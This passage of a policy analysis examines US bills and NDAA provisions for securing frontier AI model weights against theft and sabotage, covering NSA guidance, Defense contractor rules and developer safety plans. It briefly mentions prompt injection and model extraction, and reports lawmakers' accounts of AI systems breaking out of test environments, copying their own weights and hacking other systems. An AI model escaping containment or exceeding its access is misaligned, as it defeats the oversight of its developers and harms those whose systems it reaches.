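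The Senate bill's larger change is the addition of sabotage. A saboteur might corrupt a model's training data or shut down the computers it runs on, and need not steal anything. The cheap attacks on data centers that Gladstone describes are sabotage. The House bill's stated aim covers only theft, though the NSA might have included sabotage under "cyber threats." The Senate bill would also have had the NSA include ways to "recover" from an attack, which applies more to sabotage than to theft because a company can rebuild a damaged system but can't get a stolen secret back.

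Kelly's reasons for the bill explain its wider aim. In *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, a release from Kelly's office, Kelly stressed that defense, infrastructure and much of the economy increasingly run on AI: "If it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable." On that view, an attack that breaks an American model is as worrying as one that copies it. The House sponsors instead spoke mainly about China and the race to lead in AI, while Young spoke of unnamed foreign adversaries and American leadership in technology.

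The NSA would have to look beyond AI developers to what the bill calls the AI supply chain, which includes models, the computers that train and run them, training and test data, and other necessary components. The NSA would identify the parts that would most help an attacker build advanced AI or compromise someone else's.

The senators dropped the government project, so they also dropped the clause against regulation that had qualified it. But they kept much of the project's security list and turned it into advice for existing systems. The guidance would have to include procedures to protect model weights, personnel vetting, network access controls and counterintelligence. This is clearly more useful than the House text for a company that wants to know what to do now.

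The Senate bill would also make the guidance more likely to reach companies. The NSA would have to write and "disseminate" it, with detailed best practices in unclassified form. The agency would also prepare classified material for briefing "service providers," a term the bill leaves undefined. If the term includes AI developers and cloud companies, their cleared employees could receive information that the House playbook might have left in an annex for Congress.

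The separate Senate bill has not moved since it was referred to the Intelligence Committee, according to Modern Action's tracking page. The month after that referral, Congress enacted a related provision, section 6601 of the NDAA, which covers sabotage as well as theft, as Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) notes. In July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee approved its next annual bill, which the committee (2026) says would "codify and expand the role" of the AI Security Center, the office that would do the writing.

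### Is advice that binds no one worth having?

Neither bill would require developers to follow the NSA's guidance or to disclose whether they had. Congress would receive two reports on the guidance, but neither would cover its effects. The bills also wouldn't require the NSA to update the guidance, which is a serious omission because the models that need protection may be a generation newer by the time the final report arrives.

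Some evidence suggests that voluntary arrangements achieve less. In a later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts, and then compared four ways of securing AI developers. They rated voluntary collaboration with the government lowest for both security and likely compliance, because it helps only in certain areas and only at companies that take part. They rated it well on cost to industry, since companies choose their own practices. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and nobody has tried all four approaches on AI companies, but the reasoning is hard to fault.

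Supporters can reply that companies cannot follow good advice until somebody writes it. The NSA had already published some AI security guidance, including a May 2025 document on protecting data with digital signatures and records of its origin. It wrote this guidance chiefly for the military and its contractors as users of AI, and did not explain how a frontier developer could protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) expected voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the government to prove insufficient over time. But it also found that the private sector lacks national security expertise, which the NSA can supply without a mandate.

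Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the House bill a "first step," and his organization cited expert estimates that the country was years away from being able to protect weights against well-resourced states. No company could have complied with a law that required such protection immediately. The advice could also become binding later if Congress passed a law that, like the Romney bill, let an agency adopt existing guidance as its standard.

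This is a good reply where companies want better security but don't know how to get it. It is weaker where they know what to do but find it too expensive, which is likely to be common with measures against the most capable states. The government could reduce that expense without compelling anyone. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to federal personnel vetting and to government penetration testers, who break into systems to find their flaws. The Senate bill would have the NSA write about vetting but leave developers to do it themselves.

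## What has Congress already made law?

President Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 on December 18, 2025, a month after Young and Kelly introduced the Senate guidance bill. Two of its provisions deal with the theft of AI. Section 6601 directs the NSA to write security guidance, as the 2025 bills would have done, but gives it far fewer instructions. Section 1513 is stronger because it directs the Defense Department to set security requirements that the companies supplying its AI will have to follow. Neither section requires anything of companies that do no business with the department.

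### How the NSA's duty became law

The House and Senate intelligence committees write an intelligence authorization act each year, and Congress attached the last two to the NDAA. Section 6601 comes from the intelligence part of the 2026 NDAA. In negotiations, the two committees dropped the House version's government-project study and changed "playbook" to "security guidance," the Senate bill's term.

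The negotiators gave no public reason for this. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which sets out what the two committees agreed, does not discuss section 6601. It mentions model weights only in its advice that intelligence agencies choosing an AI system should try to examine the system's weights and training data to judge whether it is reliable.

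Section 6601 amends section 6504 of the fiscal 2025 intelligence act, which governs the NSA's AI Security Center. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), Congress gave the center a new function, writing guidance to defend AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries," and added a subsection describing what the guidance must cover. This has an advantage over the 2025 bills, which asked for a single document, because guidance is now part of the center's permanent work and the NSA can revise it without new instructions from Congress.

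### What survived from the 2025 bills

| Feature | 2025 bills | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses peculiar to advanced AI | House bill looked at data centers and leading developers | Kept, without naming either |
| What a rival would gain most from | House bill listed models, key components and "core insights"; Senate bill looked at the supply chain | Kept, in a form close to the Senate's |
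| Strategies against cyber threats | Both; Senate bill added recovery | Kept, with recovery |
| Sabotage | Senate bill only | Kept in part |
| Model weights, personnel vetting, counterintelligence | In the Senate bill's advice and the House bill's government-project study | Dropped |
| Government-project study | House bill only | Dropped |
| Clause against regulation | House bill only | Dropped |
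| Consulting AI developers | House bill required it | Optional |
| Deadline for the final report | 270 days (House) or 365 days (Senate) | None |
| Reports to Congress | Two | None |
| Updates | Not required | Optional |

The missing reference to weights probably matters least, because the NSA must identify the parts of AI development that would help a hostile state make progress if it got access to them. Any competent list would put the weights near the top. Losing the Senate bill's instructions on vetting and counterintelligence is a bit more serious, because section 6601 calls for strategies against "cyber threats," which may not include a bribed employee. The NSA could still cover insiders, but the text doesn't direct it to.

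The new function mentions only theft, but the list of contents asks for weaknesses that expose AI to "theft or sabotage." The sensible reading is that the guidance should cover both, since identifying ways to sabotage a data center would be of little use without advice about them.

Section 6601 drops the deadline for the NSA's work, which is a real loss. The final report would have been due on September 14, 2026 under the House bill's schedule and on December 18, 2026 under the Senate bill's. The section also doesn't require the NSA to report to Congress, so members who want to know how the work is going will have to ask.

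Congress also let the NSA decide who sees its guidance. The agency must "publish" it, but may do so at classified or unclassified levels and share it with whichever agencies, researchers and companies its director thinks appropriate. The Senate bill would have required detailed best practices in unclassified form. Under section 6601, the NSA could apparently meet its duty with a classified document that only a few companies with cleared staff see. A start-up with a valuable model but no cleared employees may get no advice.

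The law says the NSA may work with companies and researchers on the safety and security of AI models and provide computing resources for that work. Participation is voluntary. But the law doesn't include the House bill's required interviews and site visits, so the NSA could write the whole document without visiting an AI company.

Congress also dropped the government-project study, so the law does not require any agency to plan for models that companies cannot protect on their own.

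### What section 1513 asks of contractors

The House had proposed a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI. The enacted section relies mainly on the Defense Department's power as a customer and uses partnership only for consultation. The Secretary of Defense must seek to work with industry and academia on the security framework through a new or existing public-private partnership.

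Under the full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the secretary first develops a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI, then changes the department's purchasing rules so that AI contractors must follow those practices. Such changes usually go in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to the government-wide purchasing rules, but the secretary may "take other similar action" instead.

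Unlike section 6601, this section names model weights. It covers any AI system the department acquires and the components for developing and deploying it, including source code, weights, training data and details of the methods used. The framework must address theft, tampering, insider threats, counterfeit parts and poisoned data (training data altered to corrupt the model). It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

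The duties fall on companies that develop, deploy, store or host such a system under an agreement with the department. A cloud company that hosts a model under its own defense contract would therefore have to protect the model. The Romney bill would have placed that duty only on the developer.

How much this section protects depends on what it means for the department to "acquire" a system. A model that a company is still training and has not offered to the military seems to fall outside the section, even if it is the company's most valuable one. It is less clear whether the section covers a commercial model that the department uses under a subscription. If buying access counts as acquiring the system, the company would have to protect the weights wherever it keeps them, including the copies that serve ordinary customers. A company that installs a separate copy on a government network could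 argue that only that copy is covered. The definition includes "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle," which favors the broader reading. The contract rules could and should settle this, because thieves will target the copy that is easiest to steal.

### Stricter rules for more dangerous models

The framework must be "risk-based," meaning that a contractor's security must be proportional to the harm to national security or foreign policy if someone stole or tampered with the system. A model that could help plan a cyberattack would need much more than the ordinary protection given to a program that sorts travel claims. The contract rules must also fit the contractor's task, so a company that only stores a model need not take on every duty of the company that trained it.

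The secretary must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which attackers are likely to want most. The strictest requirements must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems." National security systems are government computer systems used for intelligence, codebreaking, military command, weapons or classified information.

This comparison sets a standard for how strong the protection should be, a decision the Romney bill left entirely to CISA. It is also easier to use than RAND's five levels, because the government already has rules for national security systems and people who know how to apply them. The standard is still somewhat vague, because the government protects some national security systems much more heavily than others and the section does not specify which ones the secretary should copy. National security systems are also not safe from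 everyone. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of documents from the NSA's own networks in 2013.

As far as feasible, the department must draw on NIST's computer security publications and build on its own programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. That program checks at three levels whether defense contractors protect the government's information, such as technical drawings for a weapon. Model weights differ from such information because they usually belong to the company, which may need to run them around the clock for millions of other customers. The existing program is a reasonable foundation, but it will probably need substantial additions.

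Congress wants any additional requirements for the top tier to suit all of the department's software where feasible, with special components for highly capable AI where necessary. Common rules would spare contractors from following one set for AI and another for everything else. The risk is that the department writes general rules and neglects the special components. For example, it might omit RAND's proposed hardware to cap how fast weights can leave a machine, because most software doesn't need it.

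### Weighing security against speed

When writing the contract rules, the secretary must consider their costs and benefits to the department and to American security and technological leadership. A separate paragraph of the law requires the secretary to weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the benefits of reducing security risks.

The concern is legitimate. Researchers work faster when they can easily access a model and move it between machines, and strict security prevents both. If a company had to rebuild the systems on which it develops all its models, the burden would also extend beyond the department's own projects. The company might decide that the defense contract was not worth it, and the military would then lose access to the model.

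However, both delay and theft can weaken technological leadership. A delay of a few months reduces an American company's lead over its foreign rivals, but a stolen model could erase much of that lead at once. Because the delay is certain and easy to estimate, while the theft may never happen, a secretary who is impatient for the newest models could easily give too much weight to the delay.

The balancing instruction applies to the contract rules and does not remove the top tier, because a separate paragraph says the framework must include requirements comparable to those for national security systems. The secretary has more freedom over which models to put in that tier, and could follow much of the wording but serve very little of the purpose by putting almost none in it.

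### Section 1512 and the department's own AI

Section 1512 is easy to confuse with section 1513. Even the Congressional Research Service describes section 1512 as covering counterfeit parts and extending existing frameworks, which are features of section 1513. Section 1513 leads to requirements for contractors, while section 1512 sets out how the department must secure the AI it uses.

Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy for its AI systems, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must address several attacks specific to AI, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, and model extraction, which works much like distillation. It must also cover training, audits and monitoring.

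The section also calls for a review of the department's practices. The resulting report to the armed services committees must cover AI software that staff use without permission, including models from foreign countries of concern, and whether the department needs new legal powers. This could improve the department's security, but a developer could still protect its weights poorly on its own machines without violating section 1512.

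Section 1533 overlaps somewhat with section 1513. It sets up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements. Contractors could face two sets of expectations unless the department coordinates the work.

### What was due in 2026?

| Task | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance (section 6601) | None | Agencies, researchers and companies that the NSA selects |
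| Security framework and contract rules (section 1513) | None | Defense contractors |
| Update on progress (section 1513) | June 16, 2026 | Congressional defense committees |
| Policy for the department's own AI (section 1512) | June 16, 2026 | The department |
| Report on the department's own AI (section 1512) | August 31, 2026 | Armed services committees |

The two most important items have no deadline. Section 1513 requires the framework to include timelines, milestones, funding needs and measures of success, but the secretary chooses the dates. The June update to Congress only has to describe the "status of implementation," so the department could meet that requirement even if it reported very little progress.

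The public may not learn much about any of this. The NSA can classify its guidance, and section 1513 does not require the department to publish its update. Contract rules are more visible because the government normally publishes proposed changes to the DFARS for comment. Contractors could then object to the cost, and outside experts could point out gaps.

Agencies sometimes fail to carry out even clear instructions from Congress. The 2025 intelligence act required a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later, the intelligence committees complained in their explanatory statement that the group did not exist and that repeated inquiries had gone unanswered, and they set a 30-day deadline. Section 6601, which they negotiated at the same time, has no such deadline, although the NSA may work quickly without one.

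### What the fiscal 2027 intelligence bill would add

The next intelligence bill would give companies more help with security but still wouldn't require them to improve it. The Senate committee approved its version, S. 4615, 14 to 3 on May 20, 2026, with both Young and Kelly in favor.

Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence with AI companies. The AI Security Center would have 180 days to set up the program. The center could warn a company about hackers in its network, foreign attempts to copy its model's abilities, or plans to sabotage its systems. It would also have to write procedures for removing secrets from intelligence reports so that companies could use them, a requirement the House playbook bill lacked.

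S. 4615 would limit the pilot to frontier AI developers that provide services to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes it more broadly, as a program for frontier AI developers. A developer that sells only to the public could not join, although a foreign government might want its weights just as much.

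The bill also bars the NSA from using the pilot to set standards, requirements or even "best practices." The ban should make companies more willing to talk, since nothing they reveal could become a rule through the same program. But it also makes the pilot less useful, because a company that learned of a threat through it would have to look elsewhere for help with its defenses, perhaps to the section 6601 guidance.

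Section 704 would have the AI Security Center offer researchers a secure test-bed for studying AI models, including unreleased ones if their developers agree. The NSA would use the results to give developers voluntary advice on threats to their models and on foreign misuse of them. Testing real models could produce better advice than interviews alone.

Section 704 amends the same part of the law as section 6601, but it seems to be based on the text as it stood before section 6601 passed. As written, it would create two paragraphs with the same number and make the rules about the NSA's guidance refer to the test-bed instead. It would also direct the NSA to use resources from Biden's revoked executive order on AI. Congress can easily correct both mistakes before passing the bill. Section 704 would not set a deadline for the guidance, though it would be a convenient place to add one.

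According to the committee's report, section 811 of the bill would make it a crime to send trade secrets out of the country without authorization and would extend existing laws against economic espionage. Weights that a company keeps confidential would probably qualify as trade secrets. The threat of prosecution may deter company employees in the United States, but it will do little to deter foreign intelligence officers working from their own countries.

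The committee also wants the Director of National Intelligence to assess the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of advanced AI technology, including American model weights. Although these transfers would be legal, the committee wants the assessment to cover the danger that a foreign buyer with poor security could lose the weights to a third country.

The report also asks counterintelligence officials and the FBI to brief AI companies on foreign threats. The committee had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in the government's contact with leading AI firms about these threats. It thought faster security clearances, or one-time permission to see specific classified information, would help considerably. Sharing threat information is probably the cheapest improvement available, since the government already has much of it. The committee found that the bill as a whole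 would have no substantial regulatory impact. That is accurate for the AI provisions described here, since none of them would require a company to protect its weights.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a House subcommittee's May 2026 proposal for a program to report problems with the Defense Department's AI. The program would protect staff and contractors from punishment for reporting incidents and weaknesses in good faith. In the most serious cases, the department would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before it continued using the system.

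The proposal, which was not written with stolen weights in mind, defines an incident as an AI system causing harm, breaking its limits or performing badly. Theft would not clearly count, because a stolen model may keep working perfectly for its owner. A weakness that allowed theft might qualify if it also let an attacker alter the system, but the definition does not mention confidentiality. Adding confidentiality to the definition would make the program considerably more useful for protecting weights.

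The subcommittee also proposed a framework for getting new AI models onto the department's systems quickly. This is compatible with good security, which the framework is also supposed to cover, but it suggests that the secretary will face pressure for speed when weighing the costs under section 1513. The subcommittee's sections 1512 and 1513 are unrelated to the 2026 sections with the same numbers.

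The House passed its defense bill on July 22, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), by a vote of 216 to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). As of mid-October, the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On December 3, lawmakers were still considering whether to add stricter controls on AI chips (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026).

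If Congress follows its recent practice, it will attach the intelligence bill to the defense bill once the House and Senate agree on a text. They have until January 3, 2027. If they miss that date, the pilot program and the test-bed would lapse with the intelligence bill, but sections 6601 and 1513 would stay in force.

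## Which 2026 bills rely on developers' own security plans?

Congress's 2025 provisions require nothing of a company that sells its models only to the public. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed rules that would apply to such companies. A large developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased weights. Outsiders would check whether the company followed the plan and, for the biggest companies at least, whether the plan was adequate.

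Their June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also covered jobs, research and cybersecurity. Their July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), develops only the part on frontier developers. Trahan rewrote the bill without Obernolte later that year.

### What would a plan have to cover?

The plan, or "frontier AI framework," must apply to all of a developer's frontier models and explain how the developer carries out a list of tasks. One task is "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer." The June and July texts both use this exact wording and add no detail.

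"Nonpublic" excludes weights that a developer has published on purpose, which avoids a problem with the Romney bill. "Modification" covers sabotage that corrupts a model without copying it. An "unauthorized transfer" could be the work of a hacker, an employee or the model itself. "Cybersecurity" is too narrow, because many of the attacks on RAND's list involve bribery or a break-in. A sensible developer would plan for those too, but one that left out guards and background checks could argue that the wording doesn't require them.

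The plan must also explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. Both texts therefore cover unreleased models. It was uncertain whether the Romney bill covered them.

Developers would have a year from enactment to write and publish their security plans. They would then have to follow those plans or face fines.

Publishing the details of a company's defenses would help thieves, so both texts let developers redact material to protect their cybersecurity. The public would probably see little of the part on model weights, and independent experts could not judge whether it was adequate. The July bill also requires developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy, so the department would have to guard every leading company's security plans.

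### Which developers would need one?

Both texts apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Romney bill. They then sort developers by size, counting the revenue and spending of affiliated companies.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Period measured | Previous calendar year | Previous 36 months |
| Frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue | No minimum |
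| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| Very large developer | No such category | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |

Only large and very large developers need a plan. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way."

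The July bill improves on the June draft by counting spending. A start-up that earns $20 million a year and spends $700 million a year on AI would have been entirely exempt from the June draft but would be a large developer under the July bill. However, a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to count as large, so a laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing would not need a plan, even though its weights might be as valuable as any other developer's. Congress could drop the revenue test without burdening small businesses, since very few of them spend $1 billion on AI.

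The July bill lets Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. That helps if harmless models start to exceed 10^26 operations, but not if dangerous models fall below the threshold, a problem MIRI raised in 2024. The June draft would have had CAISI advise Congress on changing the thresholds in either direction.

### Who would check the plan?

The June draft left all checking of developers' security plans to independent verification organizations, private auditors that would have needed a license from CAISI. Every large developer would have had to hire one within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. The auditor would have checked whether the plan was adequate and whether the developer was following it.

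The July bill separates these two checks. Each year, a large developer would hire an outside auditor to report whether it had "substantially complied" with its plan. The auditor wouldn't need a license, but it couldn't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depended on its findings. It would also need experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. That is the wrong expertise for this part of the plan, because someone who tests models for dangerous behavior may know little about stopping a foreign spy. The bill should also require security experience.

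Only very large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their plans were adequate. The organization would decide how often to report, but it would have to do so at least once every six months. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licenses. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, describe their methods and explain how they would keep them up to date. Licensed organizations could bring in specialists for part of the work, which might solve the expertise problem for the largest companies.

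A verifier would lose its license if its methods became obsolete. It could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This exception, which is new in the July bill, gives verifiers a good reason to record the problems they find.

The June draft would have required developers to hire a verifier within a year, even if CAISI had not yet licensed any. The July bill gives developers a year from when the Under Secretary first licenses an organization that can take on a client. This is more realistic, but the bill sets no deadline for the first license. If few organizations qualify, the adequacy of the largest developers' plans may go unchecked for several years.

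Auditors and verifiers could see unredacted records and question staff. Because this access would make them attractive targets for spies, the bill lets a developer require its annual auditors to work on its premises and take no notes or copies. Verifiers face looser rules, since the developer can impose only "reasonable security protocols" narrowly tailored to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information.

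After a verifier's report, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it planned to address any problems. The verifier would then have a week to say whether the plan was enough, and its opinion would go to the Under Secretary. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to make the changes, though it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

### Does either text set a minimum level of security?

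Neither text specifies how hard the weights must be to steal. Neither lists required measures, uses RAND's security levels, or describes the attackers a plan must be able to stop. The texts differ in what they would have Commerce do.

The June draft required the Secretary of Commerce to write any rules needed to carry out the section on plans. These rules "may include" methods for reducing catastrophic risk, so the secretary could have chosen not to set a minimum.

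The July bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to issue "minimum requirements" for plans. These would have to cover every task on the list, including weight security, and the Under Secretary would review them each year. Developers would have about six months to adapt before their plans were due. By comparison, the Romney bill had no deadline for its security standards.

The provision's effect would depend on the rule the Under Secretary wrote. The rule might require only that each plan contain a section on weight security, or it might require defenses that could stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The wording seems to allow either. The sponsors may prefer a modest rule, since the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow."

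The bill also leaves unclear whether developers can be fined for plans that fall short of the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. The fines apply to violations of the section on plans, which lists what plans must contain but does not mention those requirements. The sponsors assume in their summary that plans must meet them, and a court would probably agree, because the requirements would otherwise have little purpose. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that requires plans to meet the minimum.

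Advice from other agencies could matter indirectly, because a plan must explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices for reducing risk. If the NSA's guidance under section 6601 became widely accepted, developers would have to explain how they used it, and it would be harder to ignore because an auditor would ask about it.

### When would a developer have to report a theft?

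Both texts require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Commerce Department, even if no harm results. These include unauthorized access or changes to a frontier model's weights, and exfiltration of the weights, or copying them out of the developer's systems. A developer would have to report an employee who opened the files without permission, even if the employee copied nothing.

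Reporting a theft early makes sense because a thief may not use the stolen copy until months later. The government would have time to look for the copy and learn how the thief got in.

The June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The July bill gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, so they could not wait for a full investigation. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both texts require the developer to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Most weight thefts would probably not pose such a risk.

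The July rule applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. A laboratory with no products would have to report the theft of its weights but would not need a plan to prevent it. The Under Secretary could respond to a report from a very large developer by ordering a new assessment.

Failed attempts and distillation would not count. Thefts that nobody notices would also go unreported, so a company that monitors its network poorly would have less to report. Large developers would, however, have to explain in their plans how they identify incidents.

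Some incidents don't involve a thief. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, said in a July release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that such events should not "stay behind closed doors." An escape would count as exfiltration if the model copied its weights to another computer. Otherwise, the developer would probably have to report it as a loss of control, which is also on the list.

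Reports would be confidential, and only officials with a specific need to know and state attorneys general who opted in could see them. Congress would receive anonymous summaries each year from 2028. This protects the companies, but neither text requires Commerce to pass a report to the NSA or the FBI, or to warn other developers that the same spies may target them. The June draft would have helped companies warn each other by extending a 2015 law through fiscal 2035. According to ArcaMax, that law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The July bill does not extend it.

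### What did the July bill leave out?

The June draft would have required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to report within a year on how companies protect the weights of highly capable models. The GAO would have assessed whether physical and digital security was good enough to prevent theft and recommended action to Congress. The draft gave the GAO no power to demand records from companies, so it would have needed their cooperation.

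The July bill drops this report, which was in the draft's separate title on cybersecurity. The bill's only GAO study is an annual one on the market for verification organizations and their independence from the AI industry. That study is worth having, but Congress needs the dropped report more, because it is hard to choose a sensible minimum for weight security without knowing how secure the weights are now. Congress could restore the report at very little cost, or request one without passing any of these bills.

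The July bill also drops the draft's ban on punishing employees who report that their company is ignoring its own security plan. Employees are often the first to know. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, so an employee could reveal a theft that the company had hidden. But as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, the company could then fire that employee. An employee who knew only that security was poor would have no incident to report.

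The July bill removed the draft's expiry date. Under the draft, the requirements for plans and audits would have lapsed three years after enactment, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted. Since developers had a year to publish their plans, the plans might have protected the public for only two years. Strong security can take longer than that to build, and a company that expected the law to lapse might have put off the expensive parts.

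### Could a company promise little and pass?

A developer could write a modest plan, follow it faithfully and pass its annual audit. It would also have a legal reason to keep the plan vague, since each violation could bring a fine. A company can easily break a promise by accident if it requires two people to approve every access to its weights, but it is almost impossible to catch a company breaking a promise of "robust security".

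Developers could also weaken their commitments. If a company found part of its plan too expensive, it could change the plan and publish a justification within 30 days after the change. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would limit how much a company could weaken its plan only if they addressed how strong the protection must be.

The verification organizations are supposed to deal with this problem by judging the plan itself, but under the July bill they would do so only for very large developers. A company that spent $30 billion on AI over three years but earned only $4 billion would need just the annual compliance audit. The July bill is weaker here than the June draft, which would have required a judgment of adequacy for every company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

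The test that verifiers would apply is also a poor fit for weight security. A developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer whose model had enormous expected medical benefits might therefore pass with mediocre security, even if much better security were cheap. A better test would be whether each additional safeguard is worth its cost. Verifiers would have little reason to consider this, because the bill has them recommend only the changes a developer needs to pass.

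The developer would choose and pay its verifier, so it would be tempted to look for a lenient one. The licensing rules must address conflicts of interest, and the GAO's annual study might expose a pattern of easy passes, which are useful precautions but don't remove the temptation.

Supporters of this approach argue that a government rulebook would soon be out of date. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator." The argument is plausible for security, because attackers constantly change their methods and companies run very different systems. For example, an agency that wrote RAND's proposed cap on data transfers into a rule would have to take a side in a dispute among experts, and might force some companies to spend heavily on the wrong defense.

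This is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but a weak reason to let them choose which attackers to stop. The Under Secretary could require every plan to name the attackers it is meant to stop and include the results of realistic test break-ins, while leaving the engineering to the developer. Companies could then no longer pass by promising little. The July bill's power to set minimum requirements appears broad enough for such a rule.

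Reactions to the July bill have mostly concerned other issues. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its auditing provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered it an improvement on the June draft but opposed the bill's limits on state laws. According to a Roll Call headline, an unnamed safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

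### Trahan's rewrite and the bill's prospects

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill as pending in Energy and Commerce. One of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a September markup. Kelley reported that he also wanted new rules on containing models, following an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

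Trahan's revised version, from late 2026, would still put a regulator in the Commerce Department. Its main change is to leave stronger state laws in force, whereas the July bill would override state rules on the same subjects. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards, so the government could still make rules on what a plan must contain but would not decide how well a company must protect its weights. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would give the government more say over developers' safeguards.

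Losing Obernolte is a setback even with a Democratic House majority from January, because President Trump is less likely to sign a bill without a Republican sponsor.

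## Which 2026 proposals would let the government set safeguards?

The FRONTIER Act would leave developers to write their own security plans. Two proposals from late 2026 would give the government more say. Under the SAFE AI Act, federal officials would set safety standards and test models inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills mainly address what a model might do. They would do more to protect its weights if the government also used its new powers to check how companies store them.

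The table compares these proposals with a 2025 Senate bill that centers on federal testing.

| | Who sets the terms | Who tests | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Government evaluators | Before internal use or release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organizations | Before release | Introduced December 3, 2026 |
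| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Energy Department | Before deployment | Pending since September 2025 |

### Government evaluators inside the companies

Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues write that, under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or offered them to customers. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed too dangerous.

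CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could also make a company limit how fast its models' abilities grew or what went into developing them. It could require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. If a company's models were improving faster than its security, CAISI might be able to reduce the risk of theft by holding back the next model until its security improved enough.

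Testing before internal use is an advantage because a model is worth stealing as soon as it works. The evaluators would learn about a powerful model while only the company's own staff were using it, or earlier. The Romney bill might have missed such a model.

The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, but doesn't mention weights or theft. Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems," a danger that comes from the model itself rather than from someone stealing it.

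Weight security would still fit easily into the promised frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared state and international rules for frontier AI and found that nearly all require security measures, such as protecting weights against unauthorized access. The strictest federal proposal would probably require at least as much.

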